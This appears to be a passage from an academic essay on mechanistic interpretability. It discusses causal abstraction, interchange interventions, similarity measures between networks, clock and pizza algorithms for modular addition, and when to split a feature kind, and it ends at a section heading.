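Neither neuron alone carries S. Exchanging h₁ gives the predicted output only when b is the same in both inputs, so if b is a random digit from 0 to 9, the accuracy is 10%. Exchanging both neurons always gives the predicted output, but it copies a and b separately as well as their sum, so it doesn't show which aspect of the pair matters.

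The last row does. Since h₁ − h₂ = (a + 2b) − b, the difference between the two neurons is S. We raise S from 3 to 4 and keep h₁ + h₂ at 7, which requires h₁ = (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 and h₂ = (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5. The output is then 5.5 − 1.5 + 3 = 7, as predicted.

A direction in activation space therefore carries S. Once S and c are fixed, h₁ + h₂ does not affect the output. We could raise the sum from 7 to 100, with h₁ = 52 and h₂ = 48, and the output would still be 52 − 48 + 3 = 7.

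In a trained network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. *Distributed alignment search* looks for it by adjusting a rotation of the layer in small steps until exchanges in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The search therefore optimises the same score that researchers use to judge the alignment, although they calculate the final score on held-out exchanges.

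### When the map does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. It allows any map that one can reverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without a further restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume that

1. one could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts,
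2. different inputs lead to different states in every layer, so no information about the input is lost,
3. for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it,
4. the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer, and
5. the network always gives the correct answer.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show, for instance, that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

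In the proof, the map itself runs the algorithm. Because each state belongs to only one input, the map can identify the input from the state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and write that value into one coordinate. The other coordinates preserve the remaining information. After an exchange, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused state of the layer, and by the third assumption at least one such state leads to the output that the algorithm predicts. The network only has to give different inputs different states and have a way to reach each output.

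Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They compared individual neurons, rotations (which could include reflections) and non-linear maps implemented as small reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps matched the obvious algorithm with nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers of a trained network. Rotations matched it well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which on its own might suggest that the third layer no longer held the intermediate results in a usable form. Non-linear maps also achieved over 80% accuracy in an untrained network with random weights.

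The second task was indirect-object identification, as in the example with Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable was whether the names came in the order ABAB, as in "Ann and Ben … Ann gave it to", or ABBA, as in "Ann and Ben … Ben gave it to". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps could align them with the algorithm too. With random weights, models of every size reached an accuracy of 100%.

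The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because a random network doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. Such a network gives wrong answers without intervention but right ones after an exchange through the map, so the ability to do the task must have come largely from the map.

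A map that exists in theory can still be hard to find. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object unchanged and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for every kind of map. When they trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%. They think the map was too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

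A similar problem arose with *probes*, small models that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe is powerful enough, it can learn to compute the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the network had already done so. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Many turned to interventions to avoid the problem, but the same question now arises about the map.

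### Rocks and automata

Philosophers have had the same argument about computers in general. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that each transition in one corresponds to a transition in the other. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that by this standard every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock changes slightly all the time and is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can label its states in the first and third seconds A, and its states in the second and fourth seconds B. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, and other labels would make it run any other automaton.

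David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels fit only what the rock happened to do, whereas a system that implements an automaton would also have made the right transitions from other states. He found that even this condition was too easy to satisfy if the automaton's states had no internal structure. He therefore required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those between the components of the automaton's state, as Geiger and colleagues explain in their paper on computational explanation. They want to make this idea precise with causal abstraction, but they acknowledge that one still has to decide which maps are admissible.

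Interchange interventions incorporate Chalmers's first requirement, because they test what a network would do if one of its states were different. Putnam's labelling of a rock's states gives no reason to expect the rock to pass this test. Sutter and colleagues' maps pass it, even on exchanges they were not trained on, so the first requirement isn't enough to rule out trivial matches. Their result is still narrower than Putnam's, because it applies only when the system keeps its inputs distinct and can produce every output, and when the algorithm performs the same task as the system.

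Chalmers's second requirement may help, but only if we know what counts as a part. A non-linear map gives each variable its own coordinate, which may depend in a complicated way on every neuron in the layer. Chalmers could object that such coordinates aren't parts of the network. But if only neurons counted as parts, we would also have to reject the direction that carries S, because it depends on two neurons.

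### Many explanations of one small network

Even a tiny network can match several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They tried both of the field's main strategies. The first is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Many different circuits computed the function perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Each of the two algorithms they tried fitted in several places with perfect interchange accuracy.

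Two algorithms can always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. For example, one algorithm might compute "exclusive or" as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and another as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't". Which algorithm we attribute to a network therefore affects what we take the network to represent.

The network with three hidden neurons has the same problem. One possible algorithm first computes T = b + c and then adds a. In the network, h₂ + h₃ equals T and h₁ − 2h₂ equals a. For the base input (1, 2, 3), T is 5. If we replace this with 8, the value of T for another input, the algorithm outputs 1 + 8 = 9. We can make the same change in the network by raising h₃ from 3 to 6. This leaves h₁ − 2h₂ at 1, and the network outputs 5 − 2 + 6 = 9.

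The map for T is linear, but it isn't a rotation. With a rotation, we would have to raise h₂ + h₃ to 8 while keeping h₃ − h₂ at 1, which would make the state (5, 3.5, 4.5) and leave the output at 6. So restricting the maps to rotations favours S over T, whereas linear maps in general allow both. This doesn't show that the network adds a and b first. The output neuron adds everything in one step, so neither algorithm describes the order of the computation.

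Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has one underlying explanation, given by its own computations over the representations it has learned. They count an interpretation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations in each layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. But the two algorithms for "exclusive or" also matched the network's intermediate states, once Méloux and colleagues had translated one into the other. To choose between the algorithms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need a rule for which translations to accept.

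One could instead stop demanding a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that is good enough for prediction or control. Joshi and colleagues hold that the evidence from a set of experiments supports a whole class of explanations that those experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't distinguish the filings by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention might distinguish two algorithms that have fit the evidence equally well so far. Until then, researchers are entitled to claim only what the remaining algorithms have in common.

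### A dormant pathway

Even if an exchange along a direction has exactly the predicted effect, the network may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The following network shows how it can arise:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, which reaches it through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0.

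Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The base state is (1, 0, 1). The interchange raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and keeps h₁ − h₂ at 1. This makes h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if h₁ + h₂ carried x. The same happens for every base and source, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

The direction passes because it combines two neurons, neither of which would pass on its own. One varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but never varies. The exchange activates the second neuron, which then affects the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Makelov and colleagues say that researchers need further evidence that a direction is the one the network uses, but they don't reject exchanges along directions altogether.

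Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

A direction can certainly be a good explanation even if part of it has no effect. The direction that carries S in the worked sum is (1, −1, 0), which we can split as follows:

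(1, −1, 0) = ⅔ (1, −1, 1) + ⅓ (1, −1, −2)

Moving the state along the second part doesn't change the output, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. But the first part varies whenever the total a + b + c does, so it isn't dormant. In the network that outputs x, by contrast, the part of the direction that affects the output never varies in normal use.

### Which maps should researchers allow?

Maps need some restriction, and linearity is the obvious candidate because a neuron in the next layer can read a direction immediately. Sutter and colleagues' results also partly support it, since rotations fitted the largest language model closely only after it had learned the task. Linear maps can still isolate features that are not single directions. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, for example, a rotation can isolate the plane of the circle, and researchers can then swap one state's position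 in that plane for another's.

But a researcher who tries only linear maps might wrongly conclude that information is missing from a network. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store the sequence in a non-linear form. And researchers who assume linearity to get a meaningful result can't use that result as evidence that networks represent things linearly. Linearity can also be too weak a restriction, since it allows the dormant pathway. Some of Sutter and colleagues' rotations scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

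Another option is to require that the map work on new inputs. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with new names, even complex maps failed for the version with random weights. For the trained version, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and rotations worked fairly well. This is good evidence that the trained model distinguishes the two orders in a general way, and that the maps for the random version depended on particular names. It also suggests that non-linear maps can be informative if the test is demanding enough.

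Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about computation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. But testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the old ones in the right way. New sentences with familiar names did not reveal the problem with the maps for random networks. New inputs also can't help with "exclusive or", because it has only four possible inputs and Méloux and colleagues could check them all. They don't reveal the dormant pathway either, because it gives the predicted result for every x.

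A third restriction is that an exchange should work because the network's own later layers respond to the new state as they normally respond to such states. This fits the same-treatment rule, since a non-linear map that a researcher trained is not one of the network's own mechanisms. If the map has to compute the answer before the later layers can produce it, the experiment has not found a vehicle in the network.

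To apply this restriction, we can ask whether the parts that produce the effect of an exchange also vary in normal use, and whether later layers then respond to them. The direction for S meets this condition, but the exchange in the dormant pathway leads to (3, 2, 1), and h₂ is 0 for every input. This test is more useful than asking whether the network could reach the new state by itself, which would reject too many exchanges. In the worked sum, the state (5.5, 1.5, 3) belongs to the input (2.5, 1.5, 3). If the network only ever received whole numbers, it would never reach this state, yet h₁ − h₂ would still carry S.

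The condition would also exclude real spare parts, such as backup heads. That is appropriate for explaining how an undamaged network reaches its answer, but researchers have to include these dormant parts to explain why the network still works after damage.

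## The same role filled differently in different networks

Causal abstraction tests an explanation against one network at a time. A feature-based explanation meant to cover many networks must also hold despite the differences between them.

Networks A and B, whose hidden layers differ by a rotation, have one vehicle with two realisers. A single explanation covers both networks without mentioning the neurons, which is what a defender of the autonomy of such explanations wants.

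Other differences between networks rule out a shared feature-level explanation. Network C detects French by its accented letters, and network D detects it by common short words. They behave alike but have different vehicles. A state that tracks accented letters explains C's behaviour but not D's, so any feature-level explanation meant to cover both must be wrong about at least one. Each network can still have its own explanation.

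The two situations are easy to confuse because in both, the networks produce the same outputs even though their neurons don't match. To tell them apart, researchers need a way to compare hidden states without matching neurons.

### Comparing distances instead of neurons

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing networks by the distances between their hidden states. They showed the same m stimuli to two networks and recorded each network's hidden state for every stimulus. Within each network they measured the distance between every pair of states, which gave a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the two lists.

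Suppose one network has two hidden neurons and another has three:

| | Two hidden neurons | Three hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| State for red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| State for purple | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| State for green | (2, 0) | (1, 5, 1) |
| Distance, red to purple | 1 | 2 |
| Distance, red to green | 2 | 4 |
| Distance, purple to green | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The distances in the larger network are exactly twice those in the smaller one, so the correlation is 1. Moving, rotating or reflecting either set of points would not change the correlation. Networks A and B would therefore score 1 on any set of texts.

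Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the colours in four ways, which they compared to species with different senses. Three encoded the light each sample reflected at twelve wavelengths, as plain numbers, binary digits or overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth, the sequential encoding, gave only the sample's position in the catalogue, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The catalogue was in order of colour, so a sample's position still gave some information about its colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden neurons and different random starting weights.

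Networks with the same encoding all correlated with each other above 0.87. Networks with different encodings of the reflected light correlated above 0.8, with somewhat lower correlations for pairs that included a sequential network. Some of this agreement was present in the inputs before training. The inputs in plain numbers and in bumps correlated almost perfectly with each other, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both. The sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so the sequential networks are the best evidence that the task itself had shaped the hidden layer.

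In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. The hidden layers of the others correlated at 0.93 on average with those of different-sized networks that had the same encoding, but only at 0.23 to 0.33 with their own inputs, so they had not just copied the inputs. But networks trained on reflected light correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on catalogue numbers, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. If they are right, two networks can learn to name the same colours before further training makes their hidden layers similar, so the task does not require that similarity.

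Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version of the work in 2000. Townsend (2023) repeated its experiments in *Representation in Neural Networks* and obtained similar results.

### Does similar geometry mean shared content?

The colour networks were meant to settle a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network represents things by positions in its activation space, with similar things close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that two people's concepts could occupy the same position only if their spaces had the same dimensions, which required those dimensions to have the same meanings. On their argument, Churchland would have to assume the sameness of meaning he had set out to explain.

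Laakso and Cottrell answered that nobody needs to know what the dimensions mean, or even how many there are, because one can compare the distances between points. Churchland adopted their method in 1998. According to Shea, Churchland now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

He needs the second condition because a network that sorts musical notes might arrange them in the same pattern as another network arranges colours, and nobody would conclude from this that middle C means red. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by labelling every point with the stimulus that produced it. The distances describe how a network's vehicles are laid out, but the shared stimuli are needed to match each vehicle in one network with the right one in the other.

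In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued that similarity of content cannot replace sameness of content. A theory of meaning should specify when "Nixon is dead" is true, and being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead but doesn't make the sentence true. The theory should also explain action. Imitation diamonds are made to be as similar to diamonds as possible, yet someone may want diamonds and have no use for imitations. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter to a person's reasoning.

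They also argued that hidden layers of different sizes could not share contents. If each neuron adds a dimension of meaning, a state in the larger layer means something more specific than a state in the smaller one, just as "wet, drinkable and H₂O" is more specific than "wet and drinkable".

Shea replies that this last objection depends on the microfeatural assumption, and that layers of different sizes can have the same clusters. He agrees that contents can be similar only if they could also be identical, but sees no reason why they couldn't be. On his theory, two clusters have the same content if they track the same property, whatever their distances to other clusters. A high score from Laakso and Cottrell's method is then good evidence of shared content, provided both networks were trained on the same samples and give the same outputs. A low score is only weak evidence against shared content,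 since two networks may track the same properties with clusters in a different arrangement.

Shea's reply seems to save the claim that networks can share contents while weakening the method. The score covers a whole layer, so it can't show that a particular cluster in one network matches a particular cluster in another. Fodor and Lepore's point about respects therefore still applies to the score, even if it doesn't apply to Shea's theory of content.

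### What a high score can hide

Townsend trained networks to identify people from photographs of their faces. He used either the CAFE set, with ten people and eight expressions each, or the Yale set, with fifteen people and eleven photographs each. Most networks were 91% to 99% accurate on photographs he had kept out of training. He then compared the networks in three ways: by the distances between all photographs, between the average states for each person, and between photographs of the same person.

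| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 hidden neurons | Yale, 80 hidden neurons | CAFE, 5–25 hidden neurons | Yale, 5–25 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between people's average states | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look very similar by the original measure, but two people represented close together in one small network may be far apart in another.

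A little arithmetic shows how both results can hold at once. Eighty photographs make 3,160 pairs, and in 280 of these, a proportion p of about 0.09, both photographs show the same person. Any network that identifies people correctly is likely to put those pairs closer together than the rest. Let the gap between the two typical distances be 1, and let the distances vary around them with variance v, independently in each network. The correlation is then

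r = p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + v)

With v = 0.017, meaning that distances typically vary by 13% of the gap, r is about 0.83. Two networks could therefore score as high as the small CAFE networks even if they agreed only on which photographs show the same person.

Whether such networks share vehicles depends on how later processing uses the arrangement of their clusters. If the output layer only identifies the person, each cluster plays the same role in every network, and its distance from other clusters belongs to the realiser. But the arrangement, which differs between the networks, probably matters if we want to know which two people a network will confuse in a blurred photograph.

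Neuroscientists use the same basic method on brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed it partly because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell or region of a brain scan. Comparing distances removes the need to match them. But the method has produced contradictory results about how closely image classifiers resemble primate visual systems. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such contradictions can arise when researchers infer a shared mechanism from a high similarity score.

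C and D illustrate the danger. C's hidden state is 1 if a text contains accented letters and 0 if not, while D's is 1 if the text contains "et" or "dans" and 0 if not. For two ordinary French texts and two ordinary English ones, both networks give 1, 1, 0, 0, so the distances between texts match perfectly and the correlation is 1. If we add a French text typed without accents, C gives it 0 and D gives it 1. There are now ten pairs of texts instead of six, and the correlation falls to 0.17. The first score was perfect only because accents and these French words occurred together in the first four texts.

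Distances can also differ when the mechanism is the same. If someone multiplies one neuron's activation by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before, but many of the distances change. Distances are useful for finding pairs of networks that may share a vehicle, but they can't confirm it, because different mechanisms can produce the same distances. To confirm it, a researcher has to choose inputs that would separate the likely alternatives, or intervene on the networks.

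### Adding on a dial

Interpretability researchers have compared mechanisms most closely on *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock. Four hours after nine o'clock is one o'clock, because 9 + 4 = 13 and a clock starts again after 12. The task is small enough that researchers can completely analyse a network trained on it.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that adds on a dial with 113 positions. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a fixed step. It then uses two identities from school trigonometry:

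cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network turns the first number's angle by the second's, like the hand of a clock. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. The network does this on several circles with different step sizes and adds the scores.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues reported that other small transformers do something else. The networks that follow the "pizza" algorithm also begin with the numbers on a circle, but they take the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding the angles:

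midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite. Doubling the angle gives the sum in both cases, since two angles that differ by half a turn are the same once doubled. The network adds the two inputs' coordinates, then doubles the angle with operations similar to taking absolute values, which a few ReLU neurons can do. It never has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's.

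On a dial with 12 hours and w = 30°, 4 and 5 are at 120° and 150°. Their midpoint is at 135°, and twice that is 270°, the position of 9. 1 and 8 also add to 9, but they are far apart on the dial, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The closer the midpoint is to the centre, the less strongly the network favours the answer, because the score is now |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

| Sum | Score of the correct answer, clock | Score of the correct answer, pizza |
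|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 + 8 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 1 | 0 |

Every pair of numbers on opposite sides of the dial has its midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to determine their sum. If the dial has an odd number of positions, no two are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be much closer together on another, so using several circles can compensate. With 13 positions, numbers six apart get a factor of 0.12 on a circle with a step of 1/13 of a turn, but 0.97 on a circle with twice that step.

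Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those that had to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn the pizza.

### One algorithm or several?

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers but use partly different intermediate states, so they seem to produce one behaviour with two sets of vehicles. Researchers have had a similar disagreement about this for *group operations*, a larger class of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two shuffles of five cards into one.

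Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks solve such tasks by giving each shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches performing one shuffle after the other. For a dial, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained similar networks using sets of shuffles that share an effect, such as putting the second card on top. If the first shuffle moves the second card to the bottom and the next moves the bottom card to the top, their combination puts the second card on top and so belongs to that set. Enough such partial facts identify the combined shuffle. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, concluded that each account had described part of what the networks do, and gave a more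 complete one.

McCracken and colleagues make a similar case for modular addition in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. Each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and a few circles together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues argue that both the clock and the pizza work this way, and call the shared algorithm an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

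This needn't contradict what Zhong and colleagues found. Sorting the networks by how they combine several circles gives one algorithm, while sorting them by how the score on each circle depends on the two inputs gives two. Only the second classification predicts that a pizza network will give a higher score on that circle to the answer to 4 + 5 than to the answer to 1 + 8. Someone who only wants to know why so few circles are enough can ignore this difference.

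Researchers also disagree about how much clock and pizza differ, and a change of grain won't resolve this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons that share a circle as one group. They argue that networks with ordinary attention and networks with equal attention build representations of the same shape. If so, the contrast between clock and pizza is smaller than it first appeared, even at the finer grain.

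An algorithm can be described so coarsely that agreement between networks is trivial. All networks that add correctly share the algorithm "return the sum", just as all corkscrews remove corks. The approximate remainder theorem is more informative because it rules out some ways of getting the right answer, such as memorising every sum in a table. This justifies treating an abstract algorithm of this kind as a higher-level kind. The theorem also predicts that the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of positions.

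### Comparing networks without interpreting them

The studies of modular addition compare networks that researchers have already explained. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether one can show that two networks work the same way without knowing how they work. Their principle of *interpretive equivalence* is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

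Researchers cannot list every implementation, so they produce a sample. For each network, they find the circuit responsible for the behaviour and make a variant by changing or removing parts outside it. The variant should work in the same way as the original. They then test whether the original is more similar to its own variant or to the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can convert one network's hidden states into the other's. Such a map can also undo simple rescaling, such as multiplying a neuron's activation by ten.

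If the two networks share an interpretation, an original should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If f is the proportion of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

A congruity of 1 means that f is 50%, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks. A congruity of 0 usually means that f is 100%.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known solutions. A network receives ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and has to decide whether every number occurs exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and built a transformer for each. Four sort the list and compare it with the numbers from 1 to 10, in ascending or descending order. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of ten such numbers without duplicates must contain every number from 1 to 10. They made 100 variants of each transformer, with different designs and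 weights but the same solution. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Sun and Toneva also applied the method to language models that identify the indirect object of a sentence. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this and that Pythia models of various sizes use another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared their states on 200 sentences. The table gives the average scores and the proportions calculated with the formula.

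| Networks compared | Congruity | Original closer to its own variant |
|---|---|---|
| Different sorting solutions | 0.43 | 78.5% |
| A sorting and a counting solution | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Language models in the same family | 0.73 and 0.92 | 63.5% and 54% |
| A GPT-2 and a Pythia model | 0.13 | 93.5% |

The number of solutions to the list task again depends on how finely solutions are distinguished. The method distinguishes all six, and pairs of networks with the same solution score much higher than pairs with different ones. But the score of 0.43 also separates the four sorting solutions from the two counting ones. Whether a network sorts upwards or downwards may help explain why it fails on a particular list, but whether it contains any state for "the third-smallest number" depends on whether it sorts at all.

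Among the language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B came out as equivalent, although the second is more than seventeen times as large. This kind of result is the most useful for explanation by features, because researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one. Larger models had more components in their circuits even where the interpretation stayed the same, so the method was not just counting components. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain why.

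They also compared tasks within GPT-2. When the model predicted the next word in ordinary text, its states had a congruity of 0.48 with those for naming parts of speech. The score was clearly higher for sentence-ending marks such as full stops, and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which fits the idea that the model places such marks largely by grammar. Articles and prepositions were no closer to the grammatical task than words in general.

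The method assumes that the circuit is right, because removing a part that matters would produce a variant that works differently. It also assumes that the variants are a fair sample of everything that implements the interpretation. Changing the unimportant parts of one model may produce only similar models, so two models with the same interpretation but unrelated weights could look different. This is less of a worry for the list task, where the variants had different designs.

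This is more of a worry for the language models, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training texts and design as well as in their circuits. Any of these differences could make models within a family more alike than models from different families. Separating the effect of the circuits from the other effects would require two models from the same family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit.

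Sun and Toneva say that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that without one the definition has absurd consequences. Their method doesn't require researchers to describe the algorithm, but they still have to decide how much detail should count as part of the algorithm.

### Do large models come to share representations?

If large models converged on the same vehicles, explanations of one model by its features would also apply to others, even though developers train each model separately. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that something like this is happening. They compared which inputs each model places closest together, and found more overlap between better models, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. They attribute this to the models all learning from data about the same world.

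Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute part of this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They point out that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons alone, so they compared each score with scores from data in which they had shuffled which input goes with which state. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of states disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

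Matching neighbours could be enough for Shea's clusters, which depend on what lies close together, but not for an explanation that relies on one direction having the same effect at every distance. The problem with C and D also affects all these comparisons. Many properties occur together in ordinary photographs and captions, so two models can place the same items close together while responding to different properties.

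The smaller experiments suggest that convergence depends on the task and the size of the network. Townsend found that networks trained to sort colours developed a consistent arrangement that matched human judgements of similarity. This arrangement changed with the aspect of colour the networks had to classify. His face networks agreed on the arrangement of people when they had 80 hidden neurons, but not when they had 25 or fewer. GPT-2 and Pythia both learned to predict text but developed different circuits for the same grammatical task.

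Complete convergence would help Fodor's argument by providing generalisations that hold across models. But if a simple linear map converted each model's states into another's, the realisers would have too much in common to satisfy his third premise.

### When to split a kind

Suppose researchers find that what they call "the French feature" is a state that responds to accented letters in some models and a state that responds to short words in others. They could treat it as one kind with two realisers or split it into two kinds.

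When neuroscientists find that separate mechanisms realise what they took to be one kind, they often treat this as a reason to split it. For example, some patients with amnesia can learn a new skill by practice without remembering that they practised, so researchers concluded that "memory" covers at least two kinds, one for facts and events and another for skills. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), Craver argues that this inference has limits. He compares it with the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's argument that the self is an illusion because separate parts of the brain realise its different aspects. The two arguments look alike, but the second conclusion is much harder to accept. Separate realisers therefore don't justify splitting a kind unless there is some further reason to think that their separateness matters.

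In a network, that further reason can come from what we want the kind to explain. If we want to know why C and D both label a page of Balzac as French, it is enough to say that each has a state that responds to French. If we want to predict what they will do with text messages, where people often leave out accents, we have to split the kind. Splitting A from B would bring no such benefit as long as the next layer reads the hidden state directly.

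Separate realisers can also occur within one network, as in the patients with amnesia. Claude, for example, uses one state to name the language of a Spanish passage and another to keep writing in Spanish. Intervening on the first state leaves the ability to keep writing in Spanish intact, which gives researchers a stronger reason to split "the Spanish feature" than any difference in position or shape could.

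But each time researchers split a kind, they have less evidence about each new kind, and each new kind covers fewer systems. If they split wherever two networks differ at all, they would end up with one of Kim's local sciences for every model and have to start again with each new release.

Researchers can reduce this drawback by splitting a kind only when their purpose requires it. Clock and pizza networks can be one kind in a theory of how many circles a network needs and two kinds in a theory of which sums are hard for it. But researchers can't take a generalisation from the first theory and use it in the second. They do something close to this when they test a new model for safety by looking for a feature known from another model, having shown only that the two models give the same answers. The new model may reach those answers through a different vehicle, in which case the test can miss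 a problem because it examines a state that the model doesn't use.

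## When one network can be divided into features in several ways

Two methods for finding features can give different lists for the same weights and activations. Yet researchers who ask whether two networks share a feature assume that each network has a definite list.

The possibility of dividing one network into features in several ways threatens the autonomy of explanation by features more directly than multiple realisation does. Multiple realisation leaves the higher-level kind in place and raises doubts only about what its realisers have in common. Fodor starts from a kind such as money or pain, and Woodward's test starts from a variable that we can hold fixed while the lower level changes. If nothing settles which features a network has, there is no higher-level kind to be autonomous and no particular variable to hold fixed. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could explain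 one tiny network equally well. The doubt about features is more fundamental, because it concerns the parts that make up a circuit.

### Six features or nine

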